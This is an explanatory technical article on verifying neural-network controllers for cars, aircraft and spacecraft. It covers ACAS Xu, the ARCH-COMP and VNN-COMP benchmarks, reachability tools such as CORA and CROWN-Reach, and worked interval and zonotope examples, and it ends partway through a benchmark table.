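# Benchmarks and verification tools for physical systems controlled by neural networks, beyond ACAS Xu

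## Checking a neural network inside a control loop

A neural network control system is a machine whose commands (steering, throttle, thrust) come from a trained neural network. Researchers have built such systems, mostly in simulation, for cars, drones, aircraft and spacecraft. Some of the networks learn to imitate a conventional controller, and others learn by trial and error. Either way, nobody can tell just by reading the network's numerical weights what the machine will do in a situation that training never covered. Researchers have therefore written software that tries to prove mathematically that the machine stays within safe limits, or to find a case where it doesn't. They compare these tools on shared test problems, called benchmarks, which each consist of a trained network, equations for the machine's motion, a range of starting conditions and a property that the motion should have.

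### The loop

Adaptive cruise control is probably the easiest benchmark to picture. A car follows another car and has to hold a set speed without getting too close. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the situation with six numbers: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. Those six numbers are the state, and six is the state dimension. The physical system goes by the name of plant, and its equation has the general form

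x'(t) = f(x(t), u(t)).

Here x(t) is the state at time t, x'(t) is the rate at which the state changes, u(t) is the command from the controller, and f contains the physics. For the following car, position changes at the rate of the speed v, speed changes at the rate of the acceleration a, and the acceleration obeys

a'(t) = −2a(t) + 2u(t) − 0.0001·v(t)².

The last term is air drag. The other two make the acceleration approach the command gradually. Without drag, the acceleration would complete about 63% of the change in the first half second after a new command.

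The network computes u, the commanded acceleration, from five numbers: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. It is a feedforward network, so numbers pass through it once, layer by layer, and it keeps no memory between passes. It has five layers of 20 neurons each. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function, called the activation function, to the sum. Three activation functions are common in the benchmarks. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and tanh does the same for the range from −1 to 1.

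In this benchmark, u(t) in the plant equation changes only ten times a second. The controller reads the state, issues a command, and holds it constant until the next reading 0.1 seconds later. Engineers call this arrangement sample-and-hold, and each interval is a control step. If N stands for the network together with the arithmetic that prepares its inputs, then u(t) = N(x(tₖ)) from the reading at time tₖ until the next one. The car's command can therefore be based on a state up to 0.1 seconds old, which can change the verification result. The verification tool immrax leaves out the hold and lets the network respond continuously, so on a pendulum benchmark it analysed a different system from three other tools and found a violation where they had proved the property.

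The plant and the controller form a closed loop, in which each one's output feeds into the other. An open-loop check covers only the network, for a single pass from input to output.

A useful proof also has to cover more than one starting state. In the cruise-control benchmark, the lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2, and the following car starts at a position between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2. The initial set contains all of the infinitely many combinations of these values. The lead car then brakes, and the property (roughly, that the gap stays above a safe minimum) has to hold over a horizon of 5 seconds, or 50 control steps. The reachable set at time t is the set of all states the two cars could be in at that moment, from any start in the initial set.

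### ACAS Xu and what an open-loop check leaves out

ACAS Xu, the most familiar test problem in this field, does not include the control loop. It is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues one of five pieces of advice about an approaching aircraft, the intruder: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains that the original design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for older aircraft electronics. A set of 45 small neural networks, which together take up about 3 megabytes, was proposed as a replacement. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time left until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).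 Each has 300 ReLU neurons, five inputs for the relative position, heading and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs. The lowest output determines the advice.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver of the same name and turned these networks into a test case. The solver handles linear arithmetic combined with ReLU functions, and it could cope with networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. The properties have the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies that condition". One requires the system to command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

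ACAS Xu caught on as a benchmark because the application is serious, the networks are tiny by the standards of image recognition, and the inputs have a physical meaning, so a person can write down a sensible property. Verification still isn't trivial, because each ReLU neuron either passes its sum on or blocks it, which on paper allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations for 300 neurons. The standard collection has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 instances. The first verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gave the tools 116 seconds per instance.

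None of the 186 instances models the aircraft's motion, though. Proving the property about the intruder straight ahead guarantees only that the network commands a turn. Whether the turn gets the aircraft out of the way in time depends on speeds and turning rates, and the system may issue a different command one second later.

A network can pass an open-loop check and still cause a collision, as an invented example shows. Suppose a car is closing in at 10 metres per second on a slower car that keeps its speed, and the open-loop property requires the network to command braking whenever the gap is 20 metres or less and shrinking. A network that starts braking only when the gap reaches 20 metres, at 2 metres per second squared, passes the check for every possible input. But at that rate the car needs a gap of 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres to slow to the other car's speed, so the cars collide. Tightening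 the property to require 2.5 metres per second squared would end the approach in exactly 20 metres if the brakes responded at once, but with the lag in the cruise-control equation above it takes nearly 25.

The correct threshold depends on the plant, so an open-loop property can contain it only if its writer worked out the physics beforehand. Researchers have sometimes done this. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) cites earlier work that used the equations of motion to derive input-output properties strong enough to guarantee a safe closed loop. The paper itself includes the aircraft's motion directly in the analysis. Because parts of the ACAS X family were not public, it also introduced two open imitations, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. VerticalCAS is now a closed-loop benchmark.

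Bak and Tran (2022) checked the ACAS Xu networks in a closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from near mid-air collisions (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation) and worked backwards, second by second, to see whether any could follow from a start outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the state to a grid before each run of the network. They then replayed the starts that appeared to lead to a collision on the original networks without rounding.

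The method usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one collision, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the system turns it back into the intruder's path. In another, which takes 159 seconds to unfold, the advice flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, when the angle to the intruder wraps from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input is the cause. Checking properties of a single run of the network would not have caught a failure that builds up over so many decisions. The networks come from an early prototype, so the result doesn't carry over to systems that may be flying today. Bak and Tran also proved that no collision occurs when the aircraft's own speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version with rounded inputs.

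### Two questions and three verdicts

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) distinguishes verification, which seeks a proof that a system meets its specification, from falsification, which seeks a counterexample. For a closed loop, verification means proving that every run from the initial set satisfies the property, and falsification means finding a run that violates it. A perfect tool would settle both questions together, since answering one answers the other, but in practice they call for different methods. Reachability analysis, the main method of proof for the systems discussed here, uses the reachable set. If that set contains no unsafe states, every run is safe.

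The difficulty is that for most plants nobody can compute the reachable set exactly. Tools compute an over-approximation instead, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If even this larger set stays clear of the unsafe states, the verdict is "verified", and the method is sound, meaning that such a verdict is never wrong about the model it was given. (For a property that requires the machine to arrive somewhere, the computed set has to lie entirely inside the goal.)

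Suppose the property requires a gap of at least 50 metres, and a tool computes a range of 48 to 70 metres for the gap after five seconds. The verdict is "unknown", because the true range may be 55 to 65 metres, with the rest an artefact of the approximation, or the gap may really be 49 metres. Such a verdict is weak evidence about the machine itself, as shown by a benchmark in which a network has to bring a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) to a fixed altitude. In the results that Sasaki and colleagues collected, the tool JuliaReach could not prove the property for the full initial set because its over-approximation was too coarse, but another tool, CORA, proved it in 33 seconds. On a spacecraft docking benchmark, the simulated runs looked stable but the set CORA computed grew disproportionately large, so it is still unknown whether the property holds.

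The third verdict, "falsified", needs only one run from the initial set that violates the property. The usual way to look for one is to simulate. This works well when violations are common, but finding none doesn't settle whether the property holds. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters, the same number as in an earlier evaluation of the networks, and repeated this a hundred times on a system they already knew to be unsafe. For encounters in which the aircraft also approach each other vertically, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch, or seven in 150 million simulations, so at least 93 of the hundred batches contained none. In the collisions that simulation did find, the aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search had found a collision at 964. Random simulation is a reasonable way to estimate how often a system fails under given conditions,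 but it cannot show that the system never fails.

A tool that samples and then reports that a property holds is unsound, however many samples it takes. SobolBox, which took part in VNN-COMP 2026, does this for networks on their own, without a control loop. It estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation. This range can miss some of the true outputs, so the tool's developer describes the resulting proofs as "high-confidence but unsound".

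Simulation introduces small numerical errors when solving the plant equation, so a run that barely crosses the limit may do so only because of those errors. When a simulated run violates the specification, CORA recomputes that single run with reachability analysis to account for the errors before it returns "falsified".

Two yearly competitions supply most of the shared benchmarks. One of them, VNN-COMP, tests open-loop verification. Each instance consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. A tool has to prove that every input meeting the first condition produces an output meeting the second, or find an input for which this fails. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A few of the benchmarks come from control. Ladner and colleagues report that in one of these, cersyve, the network given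 to the tools already includes the equations of the plant and the controller.

In ARCH-COMP's category for neural network control, tools check whether all runs of the closed loop from the initial set satisfy the property over the horizon. Four tools attempted this on twelve benchmarks in 2026, without being ranked. In a separate falsification category, tools look for one run that violates the property. The controllers in the neural network category have at most a thousand neurons, while VNN-COMP includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But a closed-loop tool must analyze its network again at every control step, 50 times for the cruise controller, and any over-approximation error from one step becomes part of the input to the next.

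## How tools compute the reachable set

A reachability tool works through the horizon one control step at a time. It starts each step with a set that contains every state the closed loop could be in when the controller takes its reading, and it has to finish with a set that does the same for the next reading. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, write out the procedure behind the tool CORA, and most other tools follow some version of it:

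1. Compute a set that contains every command the network could issue for any state in the current set.
2. Combine states and commands into one set of pairs (x, u).
3. Carry all the pairs through the plant's equations for one period. The tool solves x' = f(x, u) together with u' = 0, since the command stays constant until the next reading.
4. Drop u from the result, check the property, and repeat from the set of states at the end of the period.

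Step 3 produces one set for the end of the period and a larger one that covers the whole period. A safety limit has to hold all the time, so the tool checks it against the larger set. For a goal that the machine has to reach by a deadline, the smaller set can be enough. The unicycle benchmark, for example, is a simple model of a car that reaches its goal only at the very end of a 10-second run. The developers of JuliaReach evaluate the set at exactly 10 seconds, which gives a tighter result than the set for the last stretch of time.

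Step 1 has an extra part when the network chooses from a fixed list. In VerticalCAS, the aircraft benchmark, the network scores nine advisories and selects the one with the highest score. CROWN-Reach bounds all nine scores and checks that the same advisory has the highest score everywhere in the current set.

The procedure is sound if its operations may add states but never lose any. Xie and Alanwar (2026) give the argument in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. The first set contains all initial states, and if the set at one reading contains every reachable state, then so does the set at the next. Errors also carry forward from one reading to the next, because every later step treats the added states as reachable.

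### A worked example

A made-up example has a plant with one state variable, x' = u, and a network with a single neuron, u = −ReLU(x). The controller reads x every 0.5 seconds, x starts between 1 and 2, and the property to verify is x ≥ 0. Each control step changes x by 0.5u. While x is positive, u = −x, so each step halves x. The true reachable set is [0.5, 1] after the first step and [0.25, 0.5] after the second, and x never becomes negative.

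Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute with sets, stores only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. For x in [1, 2], the command u lies in [−2, −1], so 0.5u lies in [−1, −0.5]. Adding the ranges of x and 0.5u gives [1 − 1, 2 − 0.5] = [0, 1.5]. The lower end would require x = 1 and u = −2 together, but the network issues −2 only when x = 2. Interval arithmetic does not record this dependency between the state and the command. In the second control step, u lies in [−1.5, 0] and the computed set is [−0.75, 1.5], which is more than twice as wide as the initial set, while the true set has shrunk to a quarter of the initial width. The tool therefore has to return "unknown" for a property that is true.

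Splitting reduces the damage. If the tool analyses [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2] separately, it gets [0.25, 1] and [0.5, 1.25] after the first step, or [0.25, 1.25] together. After the second step the combined range is [−0.25, 1], which still isn't good enough. Four equal pieces are just enough for two control steps. But three steps take 13 pieces and ten steps take 29,524. (For k steps the number is (3ᵏ − 1)/2, because each step makes a piece one and a half times as wide while the true values halve.)

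Splitting the ranges of several state variables multiplies the number of pieces. On the quadrotor benchmark, CROWN-Reach divides the ranges of the three position variables into eight parts each and the range of one velocity into two, which makes 1,024 independent analyses that can run in parallel. The network verifier α,β-CROWN, from which CROWN-Reach developed, can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

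The alternative is to store the relation between x and u. Every starting value can be written as x = 1.5 + 0.5α, with α somewhere between −1 and 1. The neuron's input is always positive here, so u = −1.5 − 0.5α, with the same α. After one step

x + 0.5u = (1.5 − 0.75) + (0.5 − 0.25)α = 0.75 + 0.25α,

which is exactly [0.5, 1]. The second step gives 0.375 + 0.125α, or [0.25, 0.5], again without any error and without splitting.

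### When a neuron's input can have either sign

The calculation was exact only because the ReLU did not switch between its two linear pieces. If x starts in [−1, 1] instead, a negative x produces the command 0 and does not change, while a positive x halves, so the true set after one step is [−1, 0.5]. No single straight line describes the neuron's output y = ReLU(x) over this range, so a tool that keeps a simple relation between x and y must allow some error. The next table shows how several common enclosures of the neuron affect the result.

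| What the tool records about y for x in [−1, 1] | x after one step |
|---|---|
| An interval: 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 | [−1.5, 1] |
| Two parallel lines: 0.5x ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 | [−1, 0.75] |
| A parabola with an error band: 0.25(x + 1)² − 0.25 ≤ y ≤ 0.25(x + 1)² | [−1, 0.625] |
| Two lines with different slopes: x ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 | [−1, 0.5] |
| A triangle: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 | [−1, 0.5] |

The last two match the true range in this tiny case, but both still allow pairs of x and y that the neuron never produces. In a network with several layers, such false pairs from one layer become inputs to the next.

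Splitting also reduces the error from enclosing an activation function with straight lines. If a tool splits [−1, 1] at zero, the ReLU is a straight line on each half and the error disappears. A tool can also split at a neuron deep inside the network, treating negative and positive inputs to that neuron as separate cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes CORA's entry for networks without a control loop as splitting inputs and neurons at the same time. Sigmoid and tanh have no corner to split at, but splitting still helps because a shorter piece of a smooth curve is closer to a straight line. For small pieces, halving the width reduces the error of a good linear enclosure to about a quarter.

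### The four tools of the 2026 competition

The tools that entered ARCH-COMP's neural network category in 2026 are immrax, JuliaReach, CORA and CROWN-Reach. They differ mainly in how much of the relation between state and command they preserve over a control step.

immrax, in its simpler mode, keeps a box, meaning one interval per state variable. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) describes the idea behind it. A plant with n variables becomes an "embedding system" with 2n variables, a lower and an upper bound for each original one. The lower bound of a variable moves at the slowest rate possible anywhere on the face of the box where that variable takes its lowest value. The upper bound moves at the fastest rate on the opposite face. A state can leave the box only through a face, so a single simulation of the embedding system encloses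 every run. The method is called mixed monotone reachability, because it separates the influences that raise a rate from those that lower it.

immrax leaves out the hold, so the worked example becomes a slightly different system, x' = −ReLU(x). The "box" here is the interval [1, 2], and its faces are the points 1 and 2. The tool follows both points exactly, which gives [0.61, 1.21] after 0.5 seconds.

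With more variables, boxes are subject to the wrapping effect. If the plant rotates a square of states by 45 degrees in every step, the smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides 1.41 times as long, and the next step rotates that box. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. immrax therefore has a second mode, which uses polytopes (shapes with flat faces, described by inequalities) that move with a linear approximation of the plant around one central run. Sasaki and colleagues report that immrax's developers used boxes for the cruise controller and polytopes for the other benchmarks they solved.

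JuliaReach combines two representations. For the plant it uses a Taylor model, which expresses the state as a polynomial in the initial values and time, plus an interval, the remainder, that covers whatever the polynomial misses. The user chooses the degree of the polynomial in time and in the initial values. For the network it uses zonotopes. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it, a zonotope consists of a centre and a number of directions, called generators, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. The expression 1.5 + 0.5α in the worked example is a zonotope with one generator. A network layer's weights and constants turn a zonotope into another zonotope without error. A ReLU whose input keeps one sign is exact too, and otherwise the tool uses the two parallel lines from the table. With x = α on [−1, 1], the state after one step is then

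x = −0.125 + 0.75α + 0.125β,

where β is a new factor, also between −1 and 1, for the width of the band.

JuliaReach's weak point is that at every control step it has to enclose the Taylor model in a zonotope before it can analyse the network, which discards the nonlinear relations in the polynomial. Kochdumper and colleagues identified this loss of dependencies in 2022. They were presenting a rival method, but the second author, Schilling, is also a JuliaReach developer, so the criticism is unlikely to be hostile. The 2026 version still pairs Taylor models with zonotopes. For one ReLU controller, its developers split the initial set into 240 boxes to limit the error, although two other controllers for the same cart needed no splitting.

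CORA avoids the handover by using one representation for the network and the plant. A polynomial zonotope lets the factors appear as powers and products:

x = c + Σᵢ gᵢ · (α₁^e₁ᵢ · α₂^e₂ᵢ · …) + Σⱼ hⱼβⱼ.

Here c is the centre, gᵢ and hⱼ are generators, and the exponents e are whole numbers. The factors α can each appear in many terms, which is how the set stores relations. Each β appears once and stands for an error or an unrelated uncertainty. A polynomial zonotope can have a curved outline, and applying a polynomial to one gives another. For each neuron, Kochdumper and colleagues therefore replace the activation function with a parabola, and add an interval for the difference. On [−1, 1] their formula for ReLU gives the parabola in the table, and the state after one step becomes

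x = −0.0625 + 0.75α − 0.125α² + 0.0625β.

The error term is half as large as with the zonotope. When CORA forms the pairs (x, u), the command u contains the same α as the state x, so the plant calculation can use the relation between them.

For sigmoid and tanh, CORA fits the parabola to ten sampled points and also uses sampling to bound the difference between the parabola and the function. This bound is sound, unlike those from the sampling tools in the previous section, because both functions have limited slopes (at most 0.25 for sigmoid and 1 for tanh). CORA can therefore calculate how much the difference can change between two samples. It spaces the samples closely enough to keep the error within 0.001 and adds that margin to the bound.

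In a test on small random networks with 50 neurons, the exact output sets were non-convex and had curved boundaries. Zonotopes and star sets (explained below) could only enclose them in convex shapes, while polynomial zonotopes followed the shape more closely than Taylor models did. But polynomial zonotopes grow as they pass through the network, because squaring a sum of many terms creates many more. CORA therefore has to merge terms after a layer or use straight lines instead of parabolas in the later layers. Both methods lose some of the relations. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) suspect that CORA did poorly on some of the larger systems in their own tests because of the representation's growing computational demands.

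CROWN-Reach keeps linear relations through the network and polynomial ones through the plant. Its starting point is a method called CROWN, which computes two linear functions of the network's input, one below the output and one above it:

Ax + b ≤ N(x) ≤ Cx + d for every x in the set.

CROWN works backwards through the layers from the output. At each neuron, it chooses the upper or lower line based on whether raising that neuron's value would raise or lower the output, and on which bound it is computing. α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds. For the plant, CROWN-Reach uses Taylor models from Flow*, an older library for systems without neural networks, and combines them symbolically with CROWN's bounds on the network.

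*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains the reason for this division of labour. If a tool pushes a linear Taylor model through the network directly, it relaxes each layer without regard to the later ones and the errors accumulate, while Taylor models of higher degree take too much computation. The paper's method also combines CROWN with Taylor models, and it requires the upper and lower lines to have the same slope. The command is then a linear function plus an interval, which can be inserted directly into a Taylor model. As the table shows, requiring equal slopes loosens the bound, raising the upper end from 0.5 to 0.75.

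Linear bounds leave out the network's curvature, and the resulting error grows with the width of the set. CROWN-Reach reduces this error by splitting the set, sometimes into hundreds of pieces. Its code is public, and according to Sasaki and colleagues, the developers are still preparing a paper detailing the algorithm.

### Earlier tools

The first tools that pushed sets through ReLU networks computed the outputs exactly. They split the set in two at every neuron whose input could have either sign, which can produce up to 2ᵛ sets for v neurons. NNV, a MATLAB toolbox, does this with star sets. A star set is like a zonotope whose factors must also satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so cutting it with a plane gives another star set. In a closed loop, the number of sets would keep growing with each control step. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that early methods therefore merged the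 sets into one interval or convex hull, which often caused large over-approximations. A tool that uses star sets can also avoid splitting by adding the three inequalities of the triangle from the table to the list. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020) and *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) list NNV among the entrants of those years. NNV used CORA for nonlinear plants.

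Sherlock and ReachNN* replaced the entire network with a polynomial, so that a tool for ordinary nonlinear systems could compute the reachable set. Sherlock fitted its polynomial to sampled outputs. *ReachNN* (2019) and its successor ReachNN* used Bernstein polynomials, which can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Their method works for any network whose output changes at a limited rate, whatever its activation functions. To bound the error, ReachNN* divided the state space into cells and checked them in parallel on a graphics processor. But a single polynomial is often an imprecise approximation of a whole network, and its error bound must be included at every control step. When a controller was too hard to verify, ReachNN* could train a replacement whose output changed more gradually, but the proof then covers only the replacement.

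POLAR applied the Bernstein idea to single neurons and used Taylor models for everything else. It needed Bernstein polynomials because a ReLU has no Taylor expansion at its corner. POLAR output a function from the initial state to the current one, which preserves more information than a range does. The interval part of a Taylor model, called the remainder, is a box, so the wrapping effect enlarges it with every linear operation. POLAR delayed this with "symbolic remainders", which keep a chain of linear operations unevaluated and apply it to the box only once. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, the remainders still grew quickly. *POLAR-Express* (2023) presents a later version of the tool.

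Verisig avoided approximating the activation function at all. The sigmoid σ satisfies the differential equation σ' = σ(1 − σ), so a plant solver can compute it. To evaluate a neuron with input z, let g(s) = σ(sz) for s from 0 to 1. Then

g'(s) = z · g(s) · (1 − g(s)), with g(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = σ(z).

A tool that can solve the plant's equations can also solve this one. The same method works for tanh, with g' = z(1 − g²) and g(0) = 0. Verisig rewrote the whole network this way as a hybrid system, which alternates between continuous motion and sudden switches (here, from one layer to the next), and joined it to the plant. Each neuron added a state variable, so a benchmark with a handful of physical variables became a system with many dozens, which made the analysis slow. Manganaris and colleagues add that early methods that translated the network for solvers such as Flow* often had large over-approximation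 errors. Verisig 2.0 switched to Taylor models for the neurons, but their remainders grew, as they do in POLAR.

OVERT simplified the plant instead of the network. A ReLU network is already piecewise linear, so if the plant's equations were too, one kind of solver could handle the whole loop. OVERT enclosed each curved term in the plant between two piecewise-linear functions, which turned the problem into a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, used here to record which linear piece applies. In the worked example, the solver would minimise x − 0.5y subject to y = ReLU(x) and 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, and find exactly 0.5. Errors came from the bounds on the plant and, if the tool went step by step, from the boxes it stored between steps. OVERT worked only with ReLU controllers and in discrete time, where the state jumps from one reading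 to the next, so its proofs did not cover the moments between readings. VenMAS, another entrant from 2020, also used integer programs but needed a plant that was already piecewise linear.

The next table lists what each tool can handle. For immrax and JuliaReach, it lists the activation functions in the benchmarks they solved in 2026. For Sherlock, it lists those in the published results that Kochdumper and colleagues collected. The entry for NNV refers to the star-set method in their comparison.

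| Tool | In ARCH-COMP 2026 | Activation functions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | yes | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | linear and nonlinear |
| CROWN-Reach | yes | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, custom operations | nonlinear |
| immrax | yes | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | nonlinear, without the hold |
| JuliaReach | yes | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | nonlinear |
| NNV | no | ReLU | nonlinear, through CORA |
| Sherlock | no | ReLU | nonlinear |
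| ReachNN* | no | any with a limited rate of change | nonlinear, through Flow* |
| POLAR | no | general, including ReLU | nonlinear |
| Verisig, Verisig 2.0 | no | sigmoid, tanh | nonlinear |
| OVERT | no | ReLU | nonlinear, discrete time |
| VenMAS | no | ReLU | piecewise linear, discrete time |

### Relations across several control steps

Two 2026 papers extend OVERT's approach and distinguish "concrete" reachability, which encloses the states in a new box at every control step, from "symbolic" reachability, which treats several steps as one calculation. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) puts the plant bounds and the network for k steps into a single integer program. In the worked example with k = 2, the program would contain both commands and their dependence on the starting value, and its minimum would be the true 0.25. But each further step adds another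 copy of the network, which gives the solver more integer variables to search over.

Akinwande and colleagues replace the integer program with CROWN-style linear bounds. Their tool, CLIPPER, encloses each curved plant function between two linear ones, treats the plant function as another neuron, and links the control steps into one long network. The bounds on a late state are then linear functions of the initial state. CLIPPER accepts any activation function that CROWN can bound, and was 3.5 to 1,000 times faster than two integer-programming tools on the benchmarks those tools could handle.

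CLIPPER can also split the set of states partway through the horizon, for example at the fifteenth step, where the bounds become loose. Other tools split the initial set, and the pieces may no longer be small when they reach a difficult region. On two benchmarks, with 96 pieces for each method, splitting partway through reduced the volume of the final set by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 compared with splitting the initial set, but took 25 and 15 percent longer.

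CLIPPER still reports each reachable set as a box aligned with the axes, so the wrapping effect returns when the plant rotates the set, as a turning vehicle does. The paper gives this as the likely reason CORA did better on the unicycle and on a robot navigation task. Across all twelve instances, CORA produced the smallest final set on six and CLIPPER on two. The comparison is in discrete time, where the plant's state jumps from one reading to the next, so it doesn't carry over directly to the competition's continuous-time results.

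### New set representations

The tools that use Taylor expansions share a limitation that Xie and Alanwar set out to remove. A Taylor polynomial matches a function at the centre of the set and becomes less accurate with distance. Beyond a certain distance, adding terms makes it worse. This is the distance from the centre to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. For 1/(1 + 25x²), those points are ±0.2i, so adding terms to an expansion around zero makes it worse for x beyond 0.2, even though the function is smooth there. For the standard sigmoid expanded around zero, the distance is π, and doubling the steepness of the curve halves it. Steep sigmoids occur in controllers that blend between several modes of operation.

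Chebyshev polynomials fit the function over the whole interval, and their error keeps falling as the degree rises. For 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1] with degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. Xie and Alanwar replaced Taylor expansions with Chebyshev polynomials in a polynomial-zonotope method like CORA's and changed nothing else. In closed loops, some computed sets that had grown without limit under Taylor expansions stayed bounded, and the method proved some properties whose status had been unknown.

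The gain depends on wide sets and on functions of this kind. When the dynamics are polynomial, neither expansion is used, and 280 paired runs on two such systems gave identical results. The proofs cover a plant whose state is updated at each time step by a fixed numerical formula. A proof for the continuous motion would also have to bound the formula's error and enclose the states between steps.

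*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier inputs, unlike the feedforward controllers in the competition. It uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some factors can only be −1 or 1. One hybrid zonotope can represent several separate pieces, so it can describe both branches of a ReLU without an error band.

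In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) enclose the graph of an activation function with quadratic inequalities instead of lines. They generate candidate inequalities from sampled points and keep only those they can prove algebraically over the whole range. They report tighter output sets for both smooth activations and ReLU networks, but so far only for a network on its own, which is step 1 of the procedure.

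## The twelve shared benchmarks and the properties they test

ARCH-COMP's category for neural network control opened in 2019 with five benchmarks and three tools, according to the *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019). By 2026 it had twelve benchmarks. Three concern ground vehicles: the adaptive cruise controller, the unicycle, and a robot avoiding an obstacle. Five concern aircraft and spacecraft: the collision avoidance system VerticalCAS, an airplane, a quadrotor, a docking spacecraft, and attitude control, in which a network turns a rigid body such as a satellite. The other four are classic exercises in control engineering. In TORA (translational oscillations by a rotational actuator), the network steadies a cart on a spring by rotating a weight inside it. In the single and double pendulum, it applies torque to an upside-down pendulum with one or two links. In CartPole, it balances a pole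 by moving the cart underneath.

### How the suite grew

The 2020 edition kept three of the original five problems, which Johnson and colleagues list as the cruise controller and two problems from the test collection of the tool Sherlock, TORA (number 9) and the unicycle (number 10). VerticalCAS, the two pendulums and the airplane were new that year, bringing the total to seven. Attitude control, the quadrotor and docking were added over the next three years. *POLAR-Express* traces attitude control and the quadrotor to the paper on POLAR, its predecessor, so these also began as a tool developer's own test problems. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) added navigation and CartPole, and the suite has had the same twelve benchmarks since.

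Participants choose the benchmarks in an online forum that anyone can join. According to the yearly reports, the choice involved compromises and may favour some tools. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues kept the suite unchanged because several problems were still open and a fixed suite makes it possible to see progress from year to year.

Some benchmarks have kept their names while their specifications changed. In 2020 the single pendulum could start at an angle of up to 1.2 radians, but the limit is now 1.175. The airplane had to stay within 0.5 of its original line of flight and now has to stay within 1. The boxes that the double pendulum must stay inside have also grown. All these changes make the properties easier to satisfy, so a proof from 2026 does not settle the 2020 version. Versions used outside the competition can differ more. *POLAR-Express* includes a docking problem with a network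 of two layers of 64 neurons and starting coordinates between 24 and 26. The competition's docking problem has a network of two layers of 256 neurons and starting coordinates between 70 and 106.

### Sizes, control periods and training

In the table, "3 × 100 ReLU" means three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) with 100 ReLU neurons each. The size of the large TORA network comes from Johnson and colleagues, and the sizes of the single pendulum and airplane networks come from Kochdumper and colleagues. A dash marks details missing from both the 2020 and 2026 competition reports.

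| Benchmark | State variables | Network | Control period | Control steps | Property | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 ReLU | 0.1 s | 50 | avoid a set | based on model predictive control |
| TORA, large controller | 4 | 3 × 100 ReLU | 1 s | 20 | remain in a set | based on model predictive control |
| TORA, two small controllers | 4 | 3 × 20 sigmoid; 3 × 20 ReLU with tanh output | 0.5 s | 10 | reach a set by a deadline | — |
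| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 ReLU | 0.2 s | 50 | reach a set by a deadline | copied a model predictive controller |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | nine networks, 5 × 20 ReLU each | 1 s | 10 | avoid a set | — |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 ReLU | 0.05 s | 20 | reach and stay | behaviour cloning |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | — | 0.05 s | 20 | remain in a set | behaviour cloning |
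| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | — | 0.02 s | 20 | remain in a set | behaviour cloning |
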